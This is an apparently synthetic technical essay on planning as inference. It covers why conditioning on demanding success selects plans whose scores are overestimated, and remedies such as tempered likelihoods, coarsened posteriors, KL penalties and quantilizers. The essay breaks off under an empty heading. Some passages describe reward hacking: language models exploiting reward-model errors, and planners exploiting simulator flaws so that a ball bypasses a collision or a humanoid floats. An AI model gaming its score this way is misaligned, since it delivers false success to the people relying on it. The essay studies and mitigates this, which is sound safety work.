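# Limiting how far inference moves from the prior: tempering, KL penalties, quantile conditioning and quantilizers

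## How conditioning on success selects for errors

Planning as inference uses probability theory to choose actions. A system starts with a model of which plans are likely and what tends to follow from each, assumes that it has succeeded, and infers what it probably did. Researchers use the method in robotics, reinforcement learning and theories of how the brain plans. The common way of training language models on human feedback has the same mathematical form.

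Conditioning on success selects for errors when the assumed success is very demanding. Few plans look good enough to explain such a success, and some of those look good only because the system has overestimated them. The remedies all limit how far inference can move from the original distribution over plans. They weaken the evidence, penalize distance from that distribution, condition on a good result instead of the best one, or sample at random from the better plans.

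### Inferring a plan from its success

*Planning as inference* (Botvinick and Toussaint, 2012) traces the idea of planning by conditioning on success to AI research of the 1980s. In its description, an agent has an internal model that assigns a probability to any sequence of actions, outcomes and rewards. The agent can use this model to try out plans one at a time, or it can assume that reward will come and work backward to the actions that make this assumption most plausible.

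The tutorial *social cognition* gives the example of Sally, who wants a cookie from a vending machine with two buttons. Button a gives a cookie one time in ten and button b nine times in ten, and with no goal in mind she would press either with equal probability. The probability that she presses b and gets a cookie is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and for a it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Given that a cookie came out, she therefore pressed b with probability 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. A planner that samples its action from this conditional distribution still presses a one time in ten, because it doesn't always take the best action.

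Larger cases have the same parts. The generative prior, p(x), is the distribution over plans x before anyone mentions success; a plan may be a button press, a series of motor commands or a piece of text. A success variable S equals 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. The likelihood, P(S = 1 | x), is the probability of success for a system that carries out plan x. Bayes' rule combines these into the posterior, the distribution from which the system draws its plan:

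P(x | S = 1) = p(x) · P(S = 1 | x) / P(S = 1)

The denominator is the overall probability of success under the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior sum to one. It cancels when we compare two plans, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods.

The simplest program for conditioning on success is rejection sampling, which draws a plan from the prior, keeps it if it succeeds, and otherwise discards it and draws another. *social cognition* compares this to a factory where one machine makes widgets of varying quality and a tester lets through only those above some tolerance.

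Most real tasks have degrees of success, so the usual likelihood is graded. In the standard form, given in Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), each time step has its own binary success variable, which equals 1 with probability exp(r), where r is the reward at that step. The likelihoods of the steps multiply, so their rewards add, and the posterior probability of a trajectory is proportional to its probability under the model times the exponential of its total reward. Rewards must be zero or negative because probabilities cannot exceed 1, but subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them ensures this without changing the posterior. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the practical appeal is that every advance in approximate inference becomes a candidate planning algorithm.

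Levine also points out that a preference for some actions in the prior can be moved into the reward without changing the result. A plan's rarity can therefore be measured in units of reward. A plan a thousand times less probable than another under the prior needs ln 1000, or about 6.9, more units of reward to end up equally probable.

That exchange rate gives reason to hope that conditioning is safer than plain maximization. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* argues this using pictures of cats. If a programmer adjusts an image to maximize a classifier's "cat" score, the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model trained on captioned pictures produces something that looks like a cat when asked for a picture captioned "cat". Similarly, a model trained on records of people playing a video game and conditioned on a high score imitates a high-scoring player,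 because the prior keeps its output among the things people actually do.

Conditioning on success sometimes works very well. *Critic Sequential Monte Carlo* (Lioutas, Lavington et al., 2022) took a model of human driving as the prior and approximately conditioned it on avoiding collisions. At one merging site, the collision rate fell from 2.5% to 1.0%, while the average distance between the simulated paths and those of real drivers rose only from 0.30 to 0.34. It helped that the simulator supplied exact dynamics, so a plan that seemed to avoid a collision did avoid it, and that more than 97% of cases were already collision-free under the prior.

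### Score, true value and distance from the prior

A system can only condition on what it can compute. Call this the score, r(x): the measured or modeled quality of plan x, which Levine's framework calls the reward. The true value, v(x), is how good the plan is by the designer's real standard, and the system has no direct access to it. The two differ by an error e(x):

r(x) = v(x) + e(x)

What the designer cares about is the average true value of the plans that the system actually carries out. If π is the distribution from which it draws them, that average is

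E_π[v] = Σ π(x) · v(x), with the sum running over all plans.

Two further quantities describe how far π has moved from the prior. The density ratio looks at one plan, and is the factor by which its probability has grown:

density ratio of x = π(x) / p(x)

The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) looks at the whole distribution. It is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of that ratio, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat:

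KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / p(x) )

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Conditioning on a yes-or-no event multiplies the probability of every plan that satisfies the event by one divided by the event's prior probability. This factor is the density ratio, and its logarithm is the KL divergence. For the merging site as a whole, avoiding a collision had a prior probability of about 0.975, so conditioning on it gives a density ratio of 1.03 and a KL divergence of about 0.03 nats, which is a very small move from the prior.

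### Three kinds of plan

Suppose a system's prior contains ordinary plans, good plans and a very few flawed plans that score too high, and that success means a score of 1.0.

| Plans | Share of the prior | Score | True value | Likelihood of a score of 1.0 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Good | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| Flawed | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

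Plans drawn from the prior have a mean true value of 0.899 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 0, or 0.53. Across these plans, the score has a correlation of 0.94 with true value, which is excellent by ordinary standards.

The system infers which plan it would have carried out, given that it scored 1.0. It uses the correct likelihoods, since ordinary and good plans never score 1.0 and flawed plans always do, and the correct overall probability of success, 0.001. Bayes' rule then gives the flawed plans a posterior probability of 0.001 × 1 / 0.001 = 1. This is also correct, because a system that scored 1.0 did carry out a flawed plan. The system therefore draws a flawed plan and obtains a true value of 0. If it had drawn a plan straight from the prior, it would have averaged 0.53.

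A rejection sampler would reach the same result. In a typical run of a thousand draws, it would discard 899 ordinary plans and 100 good ones and keep the one worthless plan. The density ratio of the flawed plans is 1,000, and the KL divergence is 6.9 nats, compared with 0.03 in the driving case.

The problem comes from how success is defined. The designer wants true value, but the success event refers only to the score. Conditioning on high scores therefore tends to favor plans whose scores are too high by mistake, which is called error selection.

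The prior odds favor a good plan over a flawed one by 100 to 1, but the good plan's likelihood is zero, so its posterior probability is zero for any finite prior odds. Making flawed plans a million times rarer would increase the KL divergence and lengthen the search, but it wouldn't change the posterior.

With a graded likelihood, flawed plans overtake good ones more gradually. Let the likelihood be proportional to exp(λr), where r is the score and the tilt strength λ sets how strongly the score reweights the prior. The resulting posterior is called the tilted distribution. A flawed plan scores 0.2 higher than a good one, so the tilt favors it by a factor of exp(0.2λ). At λ = 1 that factor is 1.2, far too small to overcome the prior's 100 to 1 odds in favor of good plans. The two kinds of plan become equally probable near λ = 23, and at λ = 50 flawed plans make up 99.5% of the posterior.

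*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a similar example of a language model with three possible outputs. The rarest output, with a probability of 2% under the prior, has the highest reward (0.64, against 0.62 and 0.48) but the lowest true acceptability. Under the prior, reward correlates positively with acceptability, and expected acceptability is 0.743. As the tilt strength grows without limit, the probability of the rare output approaches 1 and expected acceptability falls to 0.4.

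Conditioning on a score of 1.0 can still give poor results when some plans deserve that score, which none do in the three-plan example. If plans with a score and a true value of 1.0 make up another 0.1% of the prior, they are as common as the flawed plans, and conditioning on 1.0 yields an average true value of 0.5, slightly worse than no planning. If they make up 0.01%, it yields 0.09. The result depends on the ratio of deserved to undeserved scores at the level being conditioned on. Excellent plans usually get scarcer as that level rises, so the outcome then depends on whether large errors get scarce faster. They may not if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential.

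A careful Bayesian who knew how the score errs at its top end would not use this likelihood. She would ask how probable high true value is for a plan that scores 1.0, find that the probability is zero in this example, and avoid the flawed plans. But these errors can be hard to discover. Suppose the designer checks the score by drawing 1,000 plans from the prior and establishing the true value of each. With a probability of 37% (0.999 to the power 1,000), the sample contains no flawed plan, and score and true value agree on every plan she has checked. A demanding success event therefore selects the scores for which she has the least evidence about errors.

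### Wrong scores, luck and wrong priors

The flawed plans are an example of a wrong score, the first of three errors that conditioning can select. A score learned from data will almost certainly contain some error of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the score comes from a reward model, which estimates how useful an answer is from people's choices between pairs of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that a language model optimized against such an estimate may drift far from its starting point and exploit the estimate's weaknesses without actually improving.

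In robotics and process control, a system often learns a model of how the world responds to its actions, then scores each plan by the return the model predicts. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used the name "planner overfitting" for planning that exploits the model's errors, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) describes planning as in effect an adversarial attack by the agent on its own model, and gives an example using a simulated reactor with three valves. A neural network learned the reactor's behavior from records of a conventional controller, and an optimizer then searched for the valve settings that the network rated best. The resulting controls jumped abruptly, and the network's forecast differed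 widely from what the reactor did.

*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) reports two telling examples of a planner exploiting errors in a learned model. In a task that required swinging a ball into a cup, the model represented the collisions between ball and cup on given sequences of actions. During planning, however, the search found a sequence for which the model let the ball bypass the collision. With a simulated humanoid, the planner found actions that let the body float in midair. The ball-and-cup case shows error selection clearly, because the mistake did not appear on the sequences the researchers supplied but did appear when the planner searched for high scores.

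Planners like these optimize the forecast without a strong prior to restrain them, so they show how bad the effect can get but provide less evidence about conditioning. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022) proposes planning as inference to address the problem. It learns a distribution over whole trajectories and samples from that distribution reweighted toward high reward, so that a plan has to be both realistic and rewarding. A more powerful search also does not always find more errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners' predicted returns with the returns they then received. Every planner overestimated its return, by about 2.1 units at a planning horizon of 10 steps and about 2.5 at 30. But a planner that combined gradient-based optimization with sampling showed no sign of exploiting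 the model more than sampling alone. Some of the overestimate arose because the method fits its estimates of future value toward the high side, so the gap does not measure error selection alone.

The second error is treating lucky outcomes as if they had been chosen. When outcomes are partly random, a plan may succeed more by chance than on its merits, so conditioning on success favors gambles that happened to pay off. Levine shows that exact inference in his model produces risk-seeking behavior for this reason. This error can occur even when the score and the prior are both accurate.

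The third is a wrong prior. The model may give some plans or outcomes a probability that they don't have in reality, or it may have learned from bad behavior, and staying close to it is then poor protection. Whether an error counts as a wrong prior or a wrong score depends partly on how the problem is set up. The floating humanoid is a scoring error if a plan is a list of actions rated by a learned simulator, but it is an error in the prior if a plan is a whole trajectory, including body positions, drawn from a learned distribution.

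The remedies leave the score uncorrected, and a flawed plan keeps its 1.0 under all of them. They limit how much probability the 1.0 can add, and they act on different quantities:

- The likelihood: a power posterior raises it to a power ζ between 0 and 1, so that a high score is weaker evidence for a plan.
- The distance from the prior: a KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the expected score, so that each further step away from the prior has to earn its cost.
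- The success event: the system conditions on a good result, such as a score that one plan in ten reaches, and leaves the extreme ones alone.
- The sampling rule: a quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of the prior, ranked by score, while best-of-n draws n plans from the prior and keeps the one with the highest score.

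## Raising the likelihood to a power

A power posterior is the result of applying Bayes' rule with the likelihood raised to a power ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1:

power posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^ζ

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products still have to be divided by their total to make them sum to 1. At ζ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at ζ = 0 the evidence has no effect. Between 0 and 1, the evidence counts for less than it does in ordinary updating. If the evidence is 1,000 times as likely under one hypothesis as under another, ordinary updating multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 1,000. At ζ = 0.5 the factor is about 32, and at ζ = 0.1 it is about 2. Statisticians also call this tempering the likelihood, and many call ζ the learning rate.

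Statisticians first raised the likelihood to a power for purposes such as discounting old data, and later to protect against models they know to be wrong. In these uses, the hypotheses are values of a parameter θ, such as the true length of an object, and the evidence is n measurements. If the measurements are independent, the likelihood is a product of n factors, one for each measurement. A small mistake in the model enters every factor, so its effect grows with n. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, point out that the posterior narrows at the same rate whether or not the values of θ it narrows around fit the data well.

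As observations accumulate, the influence of a poor prior fades, but the effect of a wrong model usually remains (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). The posterior settles on the parameter value whose predictions are closest to reality in KL divergence, and its width no longer matches the real uncertainty of the estimate. Raising the likelihood to a power ζ below 1 widens the posterior, roughly as if there were only nζ observations instead of n.

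### Conditioning on data close to the observed data

Miller and Dunson derive a particular value of ζ by changing the event on which the statistician conditions. They suppose that the model generated an ideal data set X, and that the observed data set x is a slightly corrupted copy of it. Ordinary updating conditions on X being equal to x, which is false if there was any corruption. Miller and Dunson instead condition on X being close to x, and call the result a coarsened posterior.

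The derivation has five steps.

1. Measure the distance between the two data sets by the KL divergence D(x ‖ X) between the frequencies of values in x and those in X.
2. Accept any distance below a tolerance R. The size of the corruption is unknown, so give R an exponential distribution with rate α, which has a mean of 1/α. The probability that R exceeds a distance d is then exp(−αd).
3. A given ideal data set therefore falls within the tolerance with probability exp(−α·D(x ‖ X)). The new likelihood of θ is the average of this quantity over all the ideal data sets that θ could generate.
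4. If n is large, the frequencies in X nearly equal the model's own probabilities p_θ, so D(x ‖ p_θ) can replace D(x ‖ X). This divergence is a constant minus (1/n) · Σ ln p_θ(x_i), where the sum runs over the observations. Multiplying by −α and taking the exponential gives the ordinary likelihood raised to the power α/n.
5. If n is small, α/n may exceed 1, which would strengthen the evidence. The error comes from step 4, which ignored chance variation in X. That variation has a variance proportional to 1/n, and the tolerance acts like additional noise with a variance proportional to 1/α. The variances add, so the data carry as much information as 1/(1/n + 1/α) clean observations. Dividing by n gives the power:

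ζ ≈ α / (α + n)

The fifth step relies on a normal approximation, which Miller and Dunson justify for data with finitely many possible values. They describe the extension to other data as heuristic.

The effective number of observations, nζ, is αn/(α + n), which stays below α however large the sample is. With α = 100, a sample of 100 counts as 50 observations and a sample of 10,000 counts as about 99.

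Their simplest example, a test of whether a coin is fair, shows how coarsening can make a test ignore small departures from fairness while still detecting large ones. The alternative hypothesis is that the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and the two hypotheses start out equally probable. They set α = 1,250 to allow for experimental flaws that might shift the proportion of heads by about 0.02. If such a flaw makes a fair coin appear to land heads 51% of the time over 100,000 flips, their formulas give the fair coin a probability of about one in two million under ordinary updating and 96% under the coarsened posterior. If the coin instead lands heads 56% of the time, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability that it is fair falls to 0.4%.

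In a second example, Miller and Dunson estimated the number of groups in a population. They simulated data from two groups with lopsided distributions and fitted a model that assumes each group follows a symmetric bell curve. As the sample grew to 10,000, ordinary updating shifted probability toward larger numbers of groups, because it takes several bell curves to reproduce each lopsided distribution. The coarsened posterior with α = 100 stayed at two groups, the correct number, although it fitted the data less closely.

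The drawback is that a coarsened posterior never becomes certain. If the corruption is smaller than expected, the statistician has discarded good evidence, and collecting more data won't make up for the loss.

### A hundred biased observations

In both examples the right answer was among the hypotheses, and the prior gave it substantial probability. The next example shows what tempering does when the evidence is biased. Suppose a quantity has a true value of 0.5, and a statistician starts with a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She takes 100 measurements, each with random error of variance 1. Their average is 1.0 because the instrument reads 0.5 too high, which she doesn't know.

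With a normal prior and normal errors, the posterior has precision (one divided by its variance) 1 + 100ζ and mean 100ζ / (1 + 100ζ).

| Power ζ | Effective observations | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Distance from mean to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 4.9 standard deviations |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 1.4 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |

Ordinary updating almost excludes the true value. Tempering with ζ = 0.1 puts it well within the plausible range, but almost entirely by making the range three times as wide. The estimate was 0.49 too high, and tempering lowers it by only 0.08.

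Reducing ζ moves the estimate toward the prior mean of 0, and the estimate in the last row matches the truth only because the truth happens to lie along the way. The same measurements could have come from a true value of 1.5 and an instrument that reads 0.5 too low. The posterior would be the same, but every reduction in ζ would move the estimate further from the truth.

This example also shows what the coarsening formula means in practice. Suppose the statistician adds to her model an unknown bias shared by all the measurements, with mean 0 and variance 1/α. Averaging over that bias gives exactly the power posterior with ζ = α/(α + n). With 100 measurements, a power of 0.1 corresponds to a bias with a standard deviation of 0.3. If she had expected biases of around 0.5, she would have used ζ = 0.04, and her estimate would have been 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.45. So tempering is the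 correct treatment of a bias that is equally likely to be positive or negative. To learn its sign, she would need evidence about the instrument, such as its readings on an object of known size.

Jewson's review also separates getting the uncertainty right from improving the estimate. It places powers of the likelihood among the methods for getting the uncertainty right, though a single power cannot in general give every parameter the right width. Methods for improving the estimate replace the logarithmic loss behind the ordinary likelihood with one that is less sensitive to observations that are almost impossible under the model. These replacements take more computation, so *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) keeps the ordinary likelihood and adjusts its power.

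### From data to success

In planning as inference, plans take the place of parameter values, and success takes the place of data. The power posterior over plans is

P_ζ(x | S = 1) ∝ p(x) · P(S = 1 | x)^ζ

The algebra is unchanged in planning, but where a statistician has n real observations, a planner has one assumed observation. The system assumes that it succeeded, although nothing has happened yet. Real observations can show that a model is wrong, for instance when half of them are identical and the model doesn't allow for that. An assumed success contains no details that could conflict with the score, so it gives no warning when the score is wrong.

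There is also no growing sample for ζ to offset, so the power is just a choice of how strongly to condition. The nearest equivalent of sample size is the plan's length, because Levine's framework sums the rewards of the steps. Overestimating a plan's reward by 0.01 at each of 500 steps produces a total error of 5, which multiplies the plan's posterior odds by exp(5), or about 148.

The idea behind coarsening applies to plans more directly than its formula does. Miller and Dunson show that, in large samples, a coarsened posterior is the prior times the probability that the tolerance exceeds the distance. For a plan, the distance can be its shortfall from the best possible score, which is 1 − r(x) in the three-plan example. If the tolerance has an exponential distribution with rate λ, the plan's likelihood is exp(−λ(1 − r(x))). This is proportional to exp(λr(x)), the graded likelihood that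 produces the tilted distribution. The derivation requires no large-sample approximation, because each plan has a fixed score. Conditioning on exp(λr) therefore amounts to assuming that the score came within about 1/λ of the best possible.

Raising exp(λr) to the power ζ gives exp(ζλr), so tempering a graded likelihood is the same as reducing the tilt strength from λ to ζλ, or increasing a KL penalty. At λ = 50, the average tolerance is 0.02, a tenth of the gap between the scores of good and flawed plans. A power of 0.2 increases the tolerance to 0.1.

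| Power ζ | Ordinary plans | Good plans | Flawed plans | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 40.2% | 59.6% | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 29.4% | 65.7% | 4.9% | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 66.1% | 33.0% | 0.9% | 0.59 |
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.53 |

Here tempering does improve the result, and at ζ = 0.2 the system does considerably better than it would by drawing from the prior. Tempering helps because the prior, unlike the score, reflects that good plans are 100 times as common as flawed ones, and a weaker likelihood gives those odds more influence. But tempering does not distinguish flawed plans from excellent ones, and weakening the likelihood enough to remove flawed plans also brings back ordinary ones.

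### Hard success conditions

Raising the likelihood to a positive power ζ has no effect if the success condition is hard, meaning that every plan has a likelihood of either 0 or 1, because any positive power leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. For example, when success means a score of exactly 1.0, flawed plans make up 100% of the posterior whether ζ is 1, 0.1 or one in a million. The posterior changes only at ζ = 0, where it jumps back to the prior.

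Replacing the zeros with small numbers is not enough. Suppose the designer allows a one-in-a-million chance that the system registers a success for a plan that does not score 1.0. Ordinary conditioning still gives flawed plans 99.9% of the probability. Raising the likelihood to the power ζ = 0.1 turns one in a million into 0.25, and the share of flawed plans falls to 0.4%. But ordinary and good plans have the same likelihood, so the other 99.6% is divided between them as in the prior. The mean true value is 0.53, the same as with no planning.

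The likelihood must therefore vary with the score before tempering. An exponential tolerance does this, since a plan that falls slightly short keeps most of its likelihood. A fixed tolerance doesn't, because, as Miller and Dunson note, it reproduces the prior inside the accepted region and gives zero outside. It is still a hard condition, with a lower threshold.

### Results with wrong models

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report the best-known experiments in favor of tempering in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They fitted polynomial curves of degree up to 50 to points whose true relationship was a flat line at zero. Half the points scattered randomly around the line, and the other half lay exactly at the origin. The models assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, so the best single noise level was too low for the scattered points.

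With 100 points, ordinary Bayesian averaging produced a curve that followed the noise and predicted badly. Grünwald and van Ommen's method for choosing the power from the data gave about 0.4, and the resulting curve predicted well. In their main experiments, more data initially made ordinary updating worse, as the posterior moved to increasingly complex models. The points at the origin caused the trouble, even though they lay exactly on the right line, and ordinary updating also did well when they removed those points.

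Weakening the likelihood corrected the mistake instead of only widening the answer around it. The flat line was among the hypotheses and had substantial prior probability, so the prior's preference for simple curves could prevail, much as the 100-to-1 odds did in the three-plan example. However, Grünwald and van Ommen constructed the data to bring out the problem, and they say that whether it occurs in real data needs further study.

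*Synthetic likelihood in misspecified models* (Frazier, Nott and Drovandi, 2021) reports a clear failure of synthetic likelihood, a method for models that a computer can simulate but whose likelihood it cannot calculate. The method simulates data at each parameter value and checks how closely a few summary statistics match those of the real data, relative to how much they vary between simulations. In the paper's example, the parameter θ controls how strongly each value in a series depends on the previous one. The real series had no correlation between successive values, so the best value was θ = 0. But its variance was about 0.56, and the model cannot produce a variance below 1.

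With 1,000 observations, the posterior had two separate peaks away from zero and little probability near zero. At the peaks, the simulated statistics match the real ones less well than they do near zero, but they also vary more, so the mismatch is smaller relative to their spread. Frazier and colleagues then raised the synthetic likelihood to the power 0.5. The peaks stayed where they were, the probability near zero did not rise meaningfully, and the result depended little on the power they chose.

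Tempering failed in this example because raising likelihoods to a positive power changes the ratios between them but not their order. If a wrong answer has a higher likelihood than the right one, only the prior can reverse the ranking, and here the prior was uniform. Two other changes did move the posterior to the region around zero. One added an adjustable amount of extra variance to each statistic, and the other fixed the variance so that it no longer depended on θ. Both worked because they changed how the method measured the mismatch.

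McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that, as data accumulate, power posteriors with different values of ζ come to make practically the same predictions. The posteriors all concentrate on the same parameter value, and once they have, their widths hardly affect the predictions. The proof doesn't require the model to be correct. McLatchie and colleagues also varied the power from 0.01 to 100 in a simulation with normal data, and found that predictive accuracy was essentially flat across a wide range, even in moderate-sized samples. They add that tempering cannot repair badly calibrated predictions, because the model is still wrong at the value on which the posterior concentrates.

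The result has two exceptions. The power can matter in small samples, as in the simulations with 100 points. The proof also does not cover coarsened posteriors, because their effective sample size stays below α and so they never concentrate. Planning resembles the coarsened case, because the system conditions on a single assumed success and no further observations concentrate the posterior on one plan. The three-plan table shows how much the power can matter in planning.

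In *Physical Bayesian modelling of the non-linear matter distribution*, Jasche and Lavaux (2018) used tempering to reconstruct the early distribution of matter from which the galaxies around us formed, a problem with about 16 million parameters. Their model of how galaxies trace dark matter is only approximate, so they raised the likelihood to the power 0.3, citing the coarsening argument. They modeled galaxy counts with a Poisson distribution, for which this is equivalent to analyzing an evenly thinned sample containing 30% of the galaxies. Their estimate of the mass of the Coma galaxy cluster agreed with measurements from gravitational lensing. This agreement supports the analysis as a whole rather than the choice of 0.3, and Jasche and Lavaux say that making full use of the data would require a more accurate model.

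Modeling the errors in the data can be an alternative to tempering. Dust and other foregrounds, for example, can make galaxies appear more or less common in parts of the sky. *Explicit Bayesian treatment of unknown foreground contaminations in galaxy surveys* (2018) built a likelihood that allows for unknown contamination of this kind and compared it with the standard one on contaminated data. The standard likelihood produced spurious structure on the largest scales, while the new one recovered the correct amount of structure on all scales. *Towards Accurate Field-Level Inference of Massive Cosmic Structures* (2023) also uses such a likelihood. It averages over an unknown factor that multiplies the expected number of galaxies in each region, instead of weakening all the evidence equally. Writing such a likelihood requires some knowledge of the form of the error, and tempering is most useful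 to people who lack that knowledge.

### Cold posteriors

In neural networks, researchers have found cases where strengthening the evidence works better than weakening it. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and averages its predictions over that distribution. A "cold" posterior raises the entire posterior to the power 1/T, where the temperature T is below 1:

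cold posterior ∝ (prior × likelihood)^(1/T)

Cooling the posterior sharpens the prior as well as the likelihood, so the result is not exactly a power posterior with ζ above 1. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) explains that, for normal distributions, cooling narrows the distribution without moving the mean, whereas changing the power of the likelihood alone also moves the mean. In the biased instrument example, cooling to T = 0.5 would keep the estimate at 0.99 and put the truth 7 standard deviations away instead of 4.9.

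Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that deep networks for classification predicted better at low temperatures than at T = 1, which corresponds to Bayes' rule. This was a problem for Bayesian deep learning, because the posterior at T = 1 should be hard to improve on if the prior and likelihood are right. *Priors Matter* (2025) found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where colder posteriors were associated with higher scores across five temperatures on a set of small video games.

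Researchers still disagree about what causes the effect. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes several possible causes, including the prior over weights, approximate inference methods, the network architecture and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the same examples). One study it discusses concludes that the effect depends on the architecture and that augmentation cannot explain it in every model.

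Recent theoretical work supports at least two of these explanations. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* examines a common approximation that treats the weights as independent. This approximation can make predictions too uncertain, but at a suitable low temperature its predictions match those of the exact posterior, so cooling compensates for the approximation's error. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) analyzes a model simple enough to solve exactly and finds that the best temperature is above 1 when the prior is weak and below 1 when it is strong. In an experiment with a deep generative network, the best temperature also moved from above 1 to below 1 as the prior became narrower.

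The usual advice to weaken the evidence assumes that the likelihood is less reliable than the prior. In the classification experiments, the evidence was real labels, most of them presumably correct, while the priors over weights were chosen largely for convenience. A planner is in a similar position if its score is accurate and its prior comes from mediocre behavior. Raising the likelihood to a power below 1 would then keep the planner closer to that behavior for no benefit.

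## KL-regularized objectives as Bayesian updates

Tempering keeps a system near its prior by weakening the evidence. A KL penalty leads to the same distribution while leaving the evidence unchanged. The system maximizes its expected score minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the prior. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback with this objective, using the model as it was before that training as the prior.

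### Deriving the tilted distribution

For any distribution π over plans, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[r] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ p)

The coefficient 1/λ is the penalty, in units of score, for each nat of KL divergence from the prior. At λ = 12 the penalty is about 0.083 per nat, so a move of one nat has to raise the expected score by at least that much to be worthwhile. A larger λ reduces the penalty.

The derivation below follows Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, and needs only ordinary calculus.

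1. Write the objective as a single sum over plans: J(π) = Σ π(x) · [r(x) − (1/λ) · ln(π(x)/p(x))].
2. Differentiate with respect to the probability of one plan. The result, r(x) − (1/λ) · [ln(π(x)/p(x)) + 1], is the gain from adding a little probability to that plan.
3. Probabilities sum to one, so adding to one plan means taking from another. At the optimum no such transfer helps, which means that the gain has the same value, c, for every plan.
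4. Set the gain equal to c and solve for the log ratio: ln(π(x)/p(x)) = λr(x) − λc − 1.
5. Take the exponential of both sides: π(x) = p(x) · exp(λr(x)) · exp(−λc − 1).

The last factor is the same for every plan, so its only job is to make the probabilities sum to one. Writing it as 1/Z gives the tilted distribution:

π_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λr(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) · exp(λr(x))

A second proof, which Dymetman (2026) gives in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, also shows how much a system loses by using any other distribution. By the definition of π_λ,

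ln(π(x)/π_λ(x)) = ln(π(x)/p(x)) − λr(x) + ln Z

Averaging both sides under π turns the two log ratios into KL divergences:

KL(π ‖ π_λ) = KL(π ‖ p) − λ · E_π[r] + ln Z

The first two terms on the right are −λ times the objective, so

J(π) = (1/λ) · [ln Z − KL(π ‖ π_λ)]

Since ln Z doesn't depend on π, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the KL divergence to the tilted distribution. That divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is unique.

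In the three-plan example at λ = 12, drawing from the prior gives an objective of 0.53. Always choosing flawed plans gives an expected score of 1.0, but the KL divergence from the prior is 6.9 nats, and the resulting penalty lowers the objective to 0.42. The tilted distribution gives 0.63.

### The penalty as approximate inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training with this objective is Bayesian updating. Their prior is the original language model, which gives each complete text x a probability p(x). As in Levine's framework, they define a success variable with likelihood exp(r(x)), for scores r(x) of zero or less. The posterior over texts is p(x) · exp(r(x)) / Z.

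A neural network usually cannot represent this posterior exactly, and computing Z by summing over every possible text is infeasible. Variational inference, the standard method for such problems, searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior in KL divergence. Here the family is every distribution the network can produce with different weights.

Korbak and colleagues start from the probability of success under the prior:

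ln P(S = 1) = ln Σ p(x) · exp(r(x))

= ln Σ π(x) · [p(x) · exp(r(x)) / π(x)]

≥ Σ π(x) · ln[p(x) · exp(r(x)) / π(x)]

= E_π[r] − KL(π ‖ p)

The second line multiplies and divides by π(x), which turns the sum into an average under π. The third uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The last line, which is the KL-regularized objective with λ = 1, is therefore a lower bound on the log probability of success. The gap between them is KL(π ‖ posterior), so raising the bound moves the network's distribution toward the posterior.

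Korbak and colleagues absorb the penalty coefficient into the score, but keeping it separate shows how the penalty relates to tempering. With the likelihood exp(r), the power posterior is p(x) · exp(ζr(x)) / Z, which is the tilted distribution with λ = ζ. A power of 0.2 is therefore equivalent to a penalty coefficient of 5. Tempering and the KL penalty produce the same distribution, provided that training reaches its optimum.

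Under this equivalence, the number of times an update counts the evidence depends on the units of the score. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used penalty coefficient for language models, which corresponds to λ = 1,000. If exp(r) is the likelihood, that setting counts one assumed success a thousand times, which looks odd. If the developer had multiplied every score by 1,000, the same training would have λ = 1 and would count the success once.

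### Testing the Bayesian reading

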